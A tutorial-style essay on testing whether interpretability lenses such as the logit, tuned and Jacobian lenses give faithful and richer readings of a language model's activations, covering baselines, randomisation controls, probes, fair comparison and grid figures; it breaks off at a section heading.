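# How to test whether an interpretability tool's readings are faithful and richer than simpler baselines

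## What a lens reads, and what faithful and richer mean

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some of its tools translate a language model's internal states into words. A researcher picks one point in the model's computation, applies the tool and gets a ranked list such as "Mars, planet, red". Some newer tools return a sentence instead. The list is easy to read, and it sometimes contains a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, which makes it appear to show how the model reached its answer.

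Any list of words that a lens produces may have little to do with what the model's internal state carries, and a simpler tool might have produced the same list. Experiments can test for both problems, but only once we know what the lens computes and what people claim when they call its output faithful, or richer than another tool's.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, makes a good test case. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and argued that it finds concepts that two older tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, tend to miss. All three tools start from a model's intermediate activations.

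### From the residual stream to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process the text in turn. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h_next = h + F(h)

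Here h is the vector as it enters a layer and F is the layer's computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits F into two steps. An attention block first adds information from other positions in the text. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its result. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, so the residual stream acts as a shared memory. Researchers call its value at a given layer an activation.

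After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (written "norm" in the formulas) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its direction with the rescaled vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

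The model has a built-in way to turn only its last vector into words. A lens provides a way to do this for the vectors from earlier layers.

### Three lenses

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The idea is to take the model's own last step and apply it early:

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

On GPT-2, the results made intuitive sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right general kind, and still later layers gave good guesses at the next token. In one case, an intermediate layer continued "an aut" with "oreceptor", where the correct continuation was "oregressive".

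The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer, which would lose no information yet produce gibberish through the lens. Two features of transformers make that unlikely. Each layer only adds to the vector, so it can easily learn to leave the vector alone, and the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. A common training penalty on large weights also encourages the model to spread its computation over many small changes. These are only tendencies, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what is in the activations.

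On some other models the tendencies are too weak. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their diagnosis starts from the additions. The final vector equals h plus the sum of everything the later layers will add, and the logit lens sets that sum to zero. If the later layers always add something sizeable, zero is a poor guess. The coordinates may also drift, so that the same feature looks different at different depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a constant vector b at each layer:

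tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Training fits A and b to the model's output. It starts from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and minimises the KL divergence between the model's final next-token distribution and the lens's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

The J-lens also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding, but nobody fits it to the output. Suppose someone nudges the activation at position t by a tiny amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at t and at later positions t′. For small enough nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the Jacobian is the matrix of proportions. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

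J = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens: softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

By default, they average the Jacobian over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer. They average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its particular use of the concept in that prompt, and they wanted to measure the disposition. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model and the main subject of the paper, the default lens departs from the formula in a way that matters for replication. It measures effects on the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readings.

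Replacing J with the identity matrix I turns the third formula into the first. The logit lens is therefore the J-lens under the assumption that the later layers, on average, pass the vector through unchanged. The three tools differ only in the map they apply before the unembedding, so any difference between their readings comes from that map.

### A case with two words

A minimal example with two numbers, two words and no normalisation shows how the logit lens and the J-lens can read the same activation differently. Suppose the activation is h = (0.2, 1), and the directions of "Mars" and "red" in W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logit lens scores "Mars" at 0.2 and "red" at 1, so it reads "red" with a probability of about 69 percent. Suppose also that J, averaged over a thousand other prompts, swaps the two axes. Then Jh = (1, 0.2), and the J-lens reads "Mars" with the same probability.

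Which reading is right? It depends on what the later layers do on this prompt, and there are several possibilities.

The later layers may exchange the axes, as they do on average. The final vector is then (1, 0.2), the next word is "Mars", and the logit lens is wrong because the vector it read was in different coordinates. Or this prompt may be unusual, and the later layers may leave the vector unchanged. The next word is then "red", and the J-lens is wrong because it relies on the average.

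In a third possible case, the later layers leave the vector alone at its own position but exchange the axes when they carry its content to later positions. With nine later positions for each present one, J is nine parts exchange and one part identity, and Jh is (0.92, 0.28). The J-lens still reads "Mars", although the next word is "red". Both readings are right, because the model will output "red" next and this activation pushes it towards "Mars" later on.

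In each case the researcher sees one list headed by "red" and another headed by "Mars". The lists alone don't help, and neither do the probabilities, which are equal in the first two cases. In the third, "Mars" gets about 65 percent and "red" gets 69, but that gap doesn't show which word the model will produce next.

The terms "faithful" and "richer" come from a disagreement between lenses. Gurnee and colleagues show Sonnet 4.5 answering "red" to a question that requires working out "Mars" first. They number layers by percentage of depth. The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. Most people will favor the J-lens here because they know how a person would answer the question, but the model may have answered it differently.

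### What "faithful" can mean

A list of tokens is neither true nor false until someone attaches a claim to it. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues say that a reading from their own tool containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how they are related. People who call such a reading faithful may be making any of three claims.

The weakest sense of "faithful" is that the reading matches the model's coming output. If the lens gives "red" at layer 38 and the model then outputs "red", the reading was faithful in this sense. This is easy to measure, and the tuned lens is trained for it, but a lens can achieve it without using the activation. If the next word in the training text is almost always "red", a tuned lens with A = 0 and b = (0, 1) will score very well, even though it gives "red" for every h. The real tuned lens seems to come close to this in the earliest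 layers of Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues trace its advantage over the logit lens to the constant b.

A second claim is that the content is present in the activation, but "present" is ambiguous. In the toy case, exchanging the axes destroys nothing, so anything that can be calculated from Jh can also be calculated from h. If "present" means only that some calculation would extract the content, then a great deal is present in every activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in activations, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A sufficiently complex probe may compute the property itself, in which case its success shows that the property can be computed from the activation, not that it is encoded there.

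A lens has less room for this, since its map is a single matrix and perhaps a constant, but one reading on one prompt is still weak evidence that the content is present. Better evidence is a score that rises when the content should be present and falls when it should not. Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. Words such as "orange" then appeared in the J-lens readings at a substantial rate. Without the instruction the rate was about zero, so the words did not come from the copied sentence.

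A lens can miss content that an activation carries, so its absence from a reading does not show that the activation lacks it. In one task from the same paper, the model continues a passage with lines of fixed width. It breaks its lines at about the right column, so it must be keeping track of line length, yet number words are almost entirely absent from the J-lens readings.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the content. Barez and colleagues stress that this goes far beyond the previous claim, because an activation may hold information that no later layer uses. Researchers test for use by changing the content inside the model and observing the output. One such experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why the claim has to be about a specific task. They gave passages in Spanish to Sonnet 4.5 with different tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings at comparable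 rates across the tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens's directions, the model named French as the language, and gave Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

In the last result, the model obviously uses information about the language to continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, but it does not appear to need the direction that the J-lens reads as "Spanish". So the same reading, on the same passage, identifies a direction that the model uses for one task but not for another.

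The J-lens has somewhat better initial support for the strongest claim than the tuned lens, because its matrix comes from measured effects on the output rather than from fitting. But J averages the effects of very small changes over a thousand other texts, and the toy case shows how those averages can differ from what happens on a single question, such as whether the model uses "Mars" to answer this one.

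### Plausible readings

All three senses differ from plausibility, which is much easier to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". This definition of faithfulness is closest to the strongest of the three claims above. Plausibility carries no information about the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an interpretation as plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation is faithful.

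Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes an explanation of each decision. The developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns to write the way people do when they justify a decision. Nothing in its training ties the text to how the model reached that decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when something serious, such as a legal question, depends on it. An explanation that looked absurd would at least make people cautious.

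Nobody trains a lens on human explanations, but the person choosing which readings to show can still favour plausible ones. Gurnee and colleagues report that at some positions and layers the top tokens make no sense to them, and that they cannot tell whether this is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise. Someone who drops those readings and keeps the ones that fit the topic is selecting for plausibility. If the prompt is about planets, for example, "orbit" will look like a discovery because it fits the topic. Barez and colleagues see this habit across the field, where researchers demonstrate how understandable a tool's outputs are and pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

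Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no notion of faithfulness may be unrealistically strict, and they call for a graded one. A graded notion suits lenses because a lens may be right on only seven prompts in ten, in the upper half of the network, for concepts with a one-token name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view for tools that describe activations in running text. It adds a condition that also applies to lenses, which is that the check must be able to refute the explanation, so at least one possible outcome must count against the tool.

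### What "richer" can mean

A reading can be faithful and still not be worth having. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the tuned lens reads whitespace through the middle layers on a prompt that contains a poem and on another with a face drawn in text characters. This is a reasonable forecast of the next token, since the model is about to produce whitespace, but the reader could learn the same thing by running the model.

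A reading is richer if it gives correct content that does not appear in the input, the output, or a simpler tool's reading of the same activation. The content must be correct because otherwise made-up content could count as richer.

Comparing a reading with the input shows whether it merely repeats the prompt. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and a small model called OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token is often just the input token in more than half of the layers. Such a reading may be faithful, since the activation may still carry the token it started from, but anyone could have copied the word from the prompt. A stricter test is whether a person or another model might have guessed the word from the text alone, even when the prompt doesn't contain it. For example, a question about the animal that spins webs doesn't include the word "spider", but everyone who reads it thinks of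 a spider. Such a reading is interesting because it shows that the concept is active in the model at this layer and position, so its value depends entirely on its being faithful.

Comparing a lens's readings with the model's output identifies readings that are early forecasts of that output. Reading "red" at layer 38 may be useful to someone who wants to know how soon the model settles on an answer, but it doesn't show how the model gets there.

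People tend to forget the comparison with a simpler tool. In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues' appendix, the model does a sum without writing out the steps. The J-lens reads "nine", an intermediate value, and then "seven", the result, but the logit lens reads the same two words in the same order. On this prompt the J-lens adds only "arithmetic" and "math", in the layers below. That is a real difference between the tools, though much less interesting than the intermediate value. If a figure had shown the J-lens alone, readers would have credited the intermediate value to it as an advantage too.

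The length of a reading is a bad guide to whether it is faithful or rich. Every lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so printing more of the ranking gives a longer reading that will eventually include "Mars". The extra words may also repeat ideas already in the reading, which doesn't make it richer. Many tokens have similar directions, and Gurnee and colleagues note that taking the top tokens typically gives a more redundant set of concepts than finding a few directions that together rebuild the activation.

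A striking reading isn't necessarily a richer one, either. When the same team asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the J-lens readings included "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". "Consciousness" is the most striking, but a prompt that asks for introspection makes such words unsurprising. "Halfway" is duller, but it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and it suggests that the model tracks its progress through the count. It therefore has a better claim to being richer, provided that the logit lens doesn't also produce it.

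Readings in sentences carry the opposite danger to readings of whitespace, because they can have a lot of content and still be false. In the toy model, an activation of (0, 1) has nothing along the "Mars" direction. A component like the one Jacovi and Goldberg describe, attached to this model and trained on explanations that people wrote, might well produce "the model has identified the planet as Mars and is recalling its colour". That has more content than any list of tokens, including a planet, a property and an order of events. It fits the prompt, but in this model the part about Mars is false. Barez and colleagues report a similar failure in practice. A tool that puts activations into sentences may reconstruct the original prompt and infer a sensible explanation from that, and they report that recent studies have found this failure to be severe and common.

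A claim about a lens needs to be specific before it is tested. "The J-lens reveals what the model is thinking" leaves open which model, which layers, which kind of task, which sense of faithful, and richer than what. A narrower claim is that, on questions with one unstated middle step, J-lens readings from the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 include that step more often than logit-lens readings of the same activations do, and that the model uses the step to reach its answer. This claim would be false if logit-lens readings included the step just as often, or if the model reached its answer without using it.

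## Choosing the baselines and controls

The claim "J-lens readings from the middle layers include an unstated step more often than logit-lens readings do" is still too vague. "Include" could mean that the step ranks first or fiftieth, "middle layers" could mean whichever layer looked best afterwards, and "more often" could mean a difference of one question in a thousand.

People usually start from even vaguer wording. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-lens gives "a richer picture" of the model counting to five. They mean richer than the model's output, which is just the count, but a reader could easily think they mean richer than other lenses.

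A falsifiable version of the claim could be tested on 200 questions that each have one unstated step and that Sonnet 4.5 answers correctly. The J-lens and the logit lens would both be applied to the activation at the last token of each question, at one layer chosen beforehand on other questions. The claim would be that the J-lens has the unstated step among its top ten tokens at least ten percentage points more often than the logit lens does. A gap of four points would refute it. Sonnet 4.5's activations are not public, so outsiders would have to restate the claim for an open model.

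A baseline is a simpler method that the lens has to beat on the same questions. If the baseline does as well, the lens's readings are no richer. A control is a run in which the effect should disappear, for example because the activation comes from a different question. If the lens scores as well on the control, its correct readings come from something other than the activation's content, and its readings may not be faithful.

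### Comparisons that need no training

The simplest comparison is with the prompt itself. Deleting exact matches from the readings still leaves words like "planets" when the question contains "planet", and these reveal little. A better baseline takes the words of the prompt and adds each word's nearest neighbours in the model's table of token vectors. This list uses none of the model's layers, so it shows how much the vocabulary alone can account for. A harder comparison is whether someone could have guessed the step from the text, and it matters most for tools that write sentences.

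The next baseline is the model's output. For the logit lens, the model's top ten candidates for the next token are enough. J-lens readings must be compared with more of the output because the J-lens matrix also averages effects on later positions. If the model goes on to write "red, like the surface of Mars", a J-lens reading of "Mars" may be a forecast of the sixth word. The researcher should therefore let the model finish its answer and compare the reading with all of it.

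The logit lens needs no fitting and takes only one multiplication by the unembedding, so there is little reason to leave it out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tried to tell from the weights of units, the individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of a small transformer, which eight tokens drive each unit hardest. Projecting the weights through the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with activations, recovered 7 percent of the true set, compared with 1.6 percent by chance. Oskin then put each candidate token into ordinary texts, averaged the vectors that the unit's own layer received, and compared the unit's weights with each token's average. This recovered 58.9 percent. Because both methods used the same weights, tokens and units, comparing the two results shows that the whole gain came from the change of coordinates.

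A token that plays no part in the reasoning makes a good control. If the missing step is "Mars", the researcher also records how often "Saturn" reaches the top ten on the same question. If "Saturn" appears there as often as "Mars", the lens has detected the topic of planets rather than the step itself. The two words should be about equally common, since a lens may rank common tokens higher.

A random direction serves a different purpose, which is to show what a score looks like when there is no effect. One of Oskin's examples is the top-eight response share, which measures how much of a response falls on the eight tokens that get the most of it. The share was 0.105, but the random control's was nearly as high, at 0.097. Without that control, 0.105 could look like a strong preference for a few tokens, because a perfectly even response across 512 candidate tokens, a number Oskin often uses,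 would put only 8/512, or about 0.016, on the top eight.

The random figure is high because we chose the eight responses for being the largest. If we draw 512 numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and count the negative ones as no response, the eight largest hold about a tenth of the total. We should therefore compare 0.105 with 0.097, and whether the difference of 0.008 means anything depends on how much the random figure varies from draw to draw. Both figures measure how concentrated a response is, not how accurate a lens is. But a list of top tokens can mislead in the same way, since the ten highest of 50,000 scores will stand out from the rest whatever vector the lens reads. Random directions are also useful in experiments that change the model's activations.

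Researchers can build another control with little extra work from the readings they already have for other prompts. They score the reading for each question against the missing step of another question picked at random. If half the missing steps in a set are "Mars", a lens that gave "Mars" for every activation would score 50 percent before this shuffle and about 50 percent after it. A stricter version shuffles only within a topic, so that planet questions swap with other planet questions.

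Tests can also miss real effects. Oskin measured whether what one component writes matches what a later component reads. Scoring the writer through the vocabulary and the reader in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of -0.02, which looks like no connection. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates gave 0.28 for the same pairs. Another of Oskin's tests scored the share of a vector that lies in the space spanned by all the candidate tokens. This test could hardly have detected anything, because 512 directions span two thirds of a 768-dimensional space, so even a random vector scores about 0.67. Oskin's random baseline was 0.665, and real components scored no higher.

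Before concluding that a baseline is weak, it's worth checking that it works where it should. This is easy for the logit lens, because at the last layer it must reproduce the model's own next-token probabilities exactly. If it doesn't, the implementation has a bug, often in the normalisation, and outperforming it doesn't show that a J-lens is better than a working logit lens.

### Randomising the model

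A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a tool meant to show what a model has learned should give very different results on it than on the trained model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) made this idea well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier relies on. They replaced the classifier's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Some methods, such as the plain gradient, gave clearly different maps, but others, such as guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same map even after most of the upper layers were random.

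In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The classifier could still memorise its training set with over 95 percent accuracy, but the images no longer had any real relation to their labels. Some of the maps still looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with the output of an edge detector, which also traces the outline of the object but doesn't use a classifier. People find such maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a reason to call the picture a bird.

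A close parallel in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often have a language model label each feature by writing a description based on text where the feature is active. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

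Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomised copy. In the first, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the original matrix. In the second, they kept the trained embedding and unembedding and redrew everything else. The third was the model before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

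On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The noise runs scored near chance, so the procedure doesn't give everything a high score. On the smallest models, however, the randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores separated trained from random models well.

The simplest explanation for why a network that has learned nothing can have interpretable features is that its random layers still pass on which word they received. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" gets an accurate description that predicts its activity very well. Such a feature is faithful, because the activation does carry the word, but it is no richer than the prompt. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that an SAE's features might correctly reflect the simple computation that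 a random network performs. They also consider whether random layers amplify structure already in the text, and their toy experiments give some support to both ideas.

Another of their measures, how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as we would expect if later layers hold more abstract content. In randomised models it tended to stay low, with each feature tied to one token or a few. But the noise runs had a high spread throughout, so by this measure alone, noise would have looked highly abstract. The measure is informative only alongside the description score, which the noise runs fail.

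The overlap may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues point to work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably better structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that a concept in language is often rare and has its own words, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn anything extra from trained language models, but they don't rule it out.

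To run this control on a J-lens, the researcher has to recompute J on the randomised model, because the old matrix was computed from the trained layers. The most useful version keeps the trained embedding and unembedding. The activations then still contain the prompt's token vectors, and related words may still have similar directions in the unembedding. A question about planets could therefore produce "orbit" even though none of the layers between them are trained. If a word survives this randomisation, its appearance in the original reading is not evidence of what the trained layers compute.

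A trained model can mislead in the same way as a random one. Oskin trained eight copies of the same small transformer, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Three trained badly. On a variant of the test of naming a unit's eight strongest tokens, these three scored between 40.7 and 49.2 percent, while the other five scored between 33.6 and 38.4 percent. The badly trained models' activations varied less, which made them easier to predict. So a lens may look better on model A than on model B only because A is the worse model.

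### Randomising the tool

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions. The first kept random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and the second did the same with the encoder's directions. The third, which they call soft-frozen, started with random decoder directions and let each one move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

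They compared these versions on four common measures:

- **Reconstruction.** An ordinary SAE explained 0.85 of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one 0.79. The versions with a fixed decoder and a fixed encoder managed only 0.58 and 0.60.
- **Descriptions.** With a test like the one above, where guessing gives 0.5, the ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7.
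- **Finding a concept with a single feature.** Here the version with a fixed random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. The fixed encoder gave 0.65.
- **Editing facts.** The test replaces some features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The ordinary SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, the soft-frozen one up to 0.78, and the fixed random decoder 0.57 to 0.62.

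Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four measures. In most cases, the baseline that matches is the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. Its directions can turn about 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine of 0.8), and its encoder trains freely. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The near-ties show that an SAE can do well while its directions stay fairly close to where they started, which is a much weaker claim than that random directions do as well as learned ones.

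The fully random versions allow a cleaner comparison, and they fall clearly behind on reconstruction and editing. The editing score drops from about 0.73 to about 0.60, which seems enough to distinguish learned representations from random ones, although Korznikov and colleagues write that editing performance alone cannot do so. The tie on single features is more damaging. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the number of features, since among tens of thousands, some will match almost any concept by chance. Someone who searches a lens's whole vocabulary for a token that fits the prompt can likewise find one by chance.

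Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, yet one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design found 99.9 percent of them, so the task was possible. In a harder version, where some directions were much rarer than others, even the best design found only 43 percent. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict against SAEs. If a new design clearly beat the frozen versions, they would count that as better evidence that it had learned real features.

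### Probes, and asking the model

A probe is a tougher baseline than another lens because it learns from labelled examples, in this case activations from questions whose missing step is known. But the probe may compute the step itself rather than read it from the activations, a problem that Barez and colleagues discuss.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always have tag 12. Nothing in the language connects a word to its tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the pairs. On one of ELMo's layers, a linear probe and a small neural network both got about 97 percent of the real parts of speech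 right. On the random tags, the linear probe got about 71 percent right and the neural network about 93. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was about 26 points for the linear probe and under 5 for the neural network. The neural network's 97 percent is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech.

A probe with good selectivity helps interpret a lens's failures. If the probe recovers "Mars" from a layer where the J-lens doesn't, the content was there and the lens missed it. If neither recovers it, the model may not have computed it by that layer. When the two do equally well, the lens still has an advantage, because the probe can only find what someone labelled in advance, and an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding can't supply those labels.

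The last comparison is to ask the model which planet it had to work out. This requires only one more prompt, which is less work than most of the other comparisons, but the result is the hardest to interpret. The model answers in a new run on a longer text, and it may work out "Mars" again from the question without access to what happened in the first run. A correct answer therefore doesn't confirm the reading, but it does show that someone with ordinary chat access could have learned the same thing without a lens.

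The J-lens's readings in particular should often agree with what the model says when asked, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the tool to find content that the model is ready to put into words. On questions about planets, the model has no reason to hide the intermediate step, so asking will usually be enough. The J-lens is more useful where the model's answer is false or evasive, and a test that includes only honest answers will miss this advantage.

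### Keeping the comparison fair

One lens can score higher than another because someone fitted it more carefully. The amount of fitting data is the easiest thing to get wrong. When Oskin averaged activations over 32 texts instead of 4, the score for naming a unit's strongest tokens rose from 34.6 to 40.2 percent, with no change to the model or the method. The J-lens's default sample is 128,000 tokens. A tuned lens may need more, because it has to learn its matrix by gradient descent. Instead of giving both the same amount, it's better to give each tool data until its score stops improving, and to report how much it needed.

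Tuning effort is harder to equalise because much of it goes unrecorded. Suppose a researcher tries five versions of a new lens on 100 questions, and each version would find the missing step half the time on average. Chance alone will typically move each score about five points up or down. If these errors are independent, the best of the five scores will on average be nearly six points too high. The logit lens has no settings to try, so it is tested once and its score gets no such boost. Choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this advantage.

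Korznikov and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same starting weights, data order and training settings. Such training settings came from work on ordinary SAEs, so the frozen versions were probably at a disadvantage. Their ties with ordinary SAEs are therefore more impressive, but their losses are weaker evidence against them because better settings might have narrowed the gap.

The choice of layer also depends on which question is being asked. Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, so those layers are poor choices. If the logit lens does badly at the J-lens's best layer, comparing the two there shows only which tool reads that activation better. Testing whether the J-lens finds steps that the logit lens never finds requires using each tool at its own best layer, because the logit lens might give the same answer, such as "Mars",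 ten layers later.

Both tools should get the same number of tokens k, and the result should hold for more than one k. Oskin's data include a case where the winner changes with k. He compared two small transformers, one with GELU activations and one with ReLU, on how well a unit's weights identify the tokens that drive it. The scores below are corrected for chance, so guessing would score zero.

| Tokens requested | GELU model | ReLU model |
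|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 64 | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| 128 | -0.116 | 0.139 |

The GELU model is ahead with 8 tokens, the models are level with 64, and the GELU model does worse than guessing with 128. Someone who reported only one row could therefore choose which of these results to show.

Rules for leaving out cases can bias a comparison too. Oskin considered dropping units that no token clearly drives, which seems reasonable because their rankings are mostly noise. Dropping them raised the ordinary model's score by about six points, because it had more such units than the models he compared it with. The equivalent for lenses would be to drop questions on which the readings make no sense. The researcher should set any such rule before seeing scores and apply it to every tool.

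### When the tools tie

Suppose that both lenses find the missing step on 80 of the 200 questions, the J-lens alone finds it on another 30, and the logit lens alone on another 20. The J-lens leads by 55 percent to 50. Only the 50 questions on which the lenses differ are evidence of which is better, and if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. The claim at the start required a lead of ten points, so it has failed, and the evidence for a smaller lead is weak.

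Refitting a tool on different texts also helps show how big a difference between tools has to be to matter. When Oskin recomputed a unit's list of eight strongest tokens from a fresh sample of texts, the new list agreed with the old one 64 percent of the time with eight texts per sample, and 86 percent with ninety-six. If two J-lenses fitted on different texts differ from each other as much as either differs from the logit lens, there is no difference between the tools to explain.

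If a new lens only ties with a simpler tool, the simpler tool should usually win, because anyone who claims that the lens is richer has to show it. The extra computation matters less than the effort of understanding the lens, since J has to be computed only once per layer and each reading then takes one extra multiplication. Oskin avoids trained tools because each one is a second model that people have to understand before they can use it to understand the first. The J-lens does better than the tuned lens in this respect, but its users still have to know which texts went into the average and whether those texts resemble the prompt they are studying.

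If even a frozen random decoder passes a measure, a tie on that measure is no evidence of which tool is better, and the comparison needs a better measure. Two tools can also tie in total score but have different strengths, for instance if one lens does well on arithmetic and the other on geography.

The two lenses together give up to twenty tokens per question, so the fair comparison for the pair is the logit lens with its top twenty tokens. The pair finds the step on 130 questions, more than either lens finds alone, but without that comparison this isn't a reason to recommend running both.

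## Making and judging figures of top tokens

Most people first see a lens's readings in a figure rather than a table of scores. The usual figure is a grid with one column for each token of the text and one row for each layer of the model. Each cell shows the lens's top-ranked token at that layer and position, so a reader can follow a column upwards to see how the top token changes across layers.

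The 2020 plots in *interpreting GPT* already had this layout. They show GPT-2's predictions on two ten-token stretches of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The input runs along the bottom and the correct next tokens along the top. Colour shows the score of each top prediction, and an outline marks the cells where that prediction matches the model's final one. To save space, nostalgebraist left out every other intermediate layer.

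Many of the early guesses are wrong, and nostalgebraist reads them generously. After "GPT-3, an", some layers guess "enormous" or "massive", and the post's comment is "not wrong!" After "model with 175", the guess is "million" instead of "billion". These comments are partly jokes, but they show how easily we find sense in a wrong guess.

The post used the grids to argue that intermediate activations make sense at all when multiplied by the unembedding. A few sensible columns support that claim fairly well, because a model that rotated its vectors at every layer would give gibberish in nearly every cell. But a few columns aren't enough to show that one lens is better than another, because for that we need to know how often each gives sensible readings.

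Nostalgebraist also called the top guess "a reductive window" on the full distribution and added plots of ranks and KL divergences. Almost none of the top guesses looked like the input token, so nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input after the first layer. Two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. Plotting that comparison changed the conclusion, because many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the model preserved "plasma", a rare word that it had to copy later, strikingly well. A grid that prints only the top-ranked token can't show this.

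The first figure of Belrose and colleagues' tuned-lens paper has two such grids, one above the other. Both show GPT-Neo-2.7B processing part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gives plausible words earlier. This is despite the logit lens keeping the model's last layer, a fix that nostalgebraist devised because the lens was failing on GPT-Neo models. The figure therefore shows the tuned lens repairing a known failure, not how the two lenses compare on GPT-2, where the logit lens works reasonably well. For comparisons across models, Belrose and colleagues rely on scores instead.

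### Six chosen prompts

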